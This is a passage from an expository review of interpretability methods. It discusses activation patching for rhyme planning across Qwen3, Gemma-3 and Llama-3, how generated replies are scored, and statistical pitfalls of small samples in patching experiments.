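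At least one patch succeeded for 99.5% of problems in Llama, which is the headline result. This is a weak test because each problem received a patch from every token of its solution at about half the layers, probably more than 2,000 patches. With 2,000 independent attempts, a success rate of 0.27% per patch would produce the same 99.5%. The share of patches that succeeded is more informative, and its median was 8.1% where the worked solution had reached the wrong answer.

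### Rhymes and the end of the line

A model may not write the rhyming word until the end of a line. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested where models store the information that determines the rhyme. They gave each model the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and patched in activations from the same line ending in "fear". The readout was the share of generated second lines that rhymed with the patched-in word. After one successful patch, the second line ended with "someone would appear".

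Each patch changed one position in the prompt, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, with no further intervention during generation. The table shows the results of patching all layers at that position, with 20 sampled continuations for each of five prompt pairs.

| Family | Model sizes | Rhymes with donor, last word patched (%) | Rhymes with donor, line break patched (%) |
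|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 1, 15, 42, 53, 63, 76 | 7, 2, 7, 2, 7, 1 |
| Gemma-3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 37, 78, 90, 85 | 1, 0, 0, 67 |
| Llama-3 | 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B | 59, 87, 79, 75 | 2, 0, 0, 2 |

The last-word effect grows with size throughout the Qwen3 family, but peaks at 12B in Gemma-3 and 3B in Llama-3. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the last word, so patching every layer at that word is almost the same as changing the word. The percentages are therefore close to the rate at which each model would rhyme if given the donor's line. The increase in Qwen3 may mostly show that larger models are better at rhyming.

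Patching the line break had almost no effect except in Gemma-3-27B. Yet Ma and Rui could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest model of each family. The other models may not use that information, or the unchanged last word may outweigh it. Patching the line break tests whether the patch can produce the new rhyme while the old rhyme word is still in the prompt. It does not test whether the model would fail to rhyme without the information stored at the line break.

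In Gemma-3-27B, patching single layers showed the influence on the rhyme moving from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads. Patching all five together at the line break produced the donor's rhyme in 46% of continuations, while patching any one alone had no measurable effect. However, an increase in the chance of the donor's rhyme from 0.1% to 1% from one head would probably not be detectable in 100 samples, but could be detectable in the log-probability of a rhyming word.

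### Turning replies into scores

Any readout of generated text needs a rule for what counts as success. Exact matching is clear but rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Extracting the last number avoids that problem in arithmetic, but can accept a number that the model reached by accident. In the experiment by Mehrafarin and colleagues, one successful patch produced only "12." in reply to a question about the cost of birthday candles. The correct answer was $12, but the question also said that one of the children was 12, so the model may have copied the age.

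Overlap scores give partial credit, which can mislead for names and numbers. If the reference answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a reply of "Wilhelm Conrad Schmidt" shares two of the three words but names the wrong person. Yang and colleagues found that token matching gave every method in their table a score 5 to 11 points higher than a judge model did.

A judge can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently, but it may make systematic errors. McKenzie and colleagues compared their judge with four other models and found no significant differences in the results. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one judge, but the judges could share the same errors, so a comparison with human ratings is still useful.

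As with the steered stories, an intervention can appear to work while damaging the text. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) steered Gemma 2 to write about coffee. The coherence rating of its example replies fell from 6 at a suitable steering strength to 2 at an excessive one. Counting mentions of coffee would not show this decline. The rhyme readout has the same limitation. One patched couplet about happy children ended with "until they all became a toy", which rhymes with "joy" as intended but makes little sense.

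Greedy decoding gives one reply per prompt, so it can't show how close the model was to writing a different one. Repeated sampling estimates how often each outcome occurs, but 20 replies to one prompt are less informative than one reply to each of 20 prompts. For the strongest single-layer patch at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, the success rate varied from 40% to 90% across the five prompt pairs, with a mean of 63%. Ma and Rui therefore calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole pairs, which gave an interval of 48% to 78%. Treating all 100 replies as independent would have narrowed it to about 53% to 72%.

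Small samples can also make the same intervention appear to have different effects. Akarlar used eight prompts with three trials each. Patching layer 20 at the first generated token corrected 29.2% of false completions (7 of 24) in one experiment and 12.5% (3 of 24) in another. Akarlar reports that patching four consecutive tokens raised the rate from 12.5% to 33.3%, and takes this as evidence that correction needs a sustained intervention. But 33.3% is 8 of 24, only one more than the single patch corrected in the first experiment.
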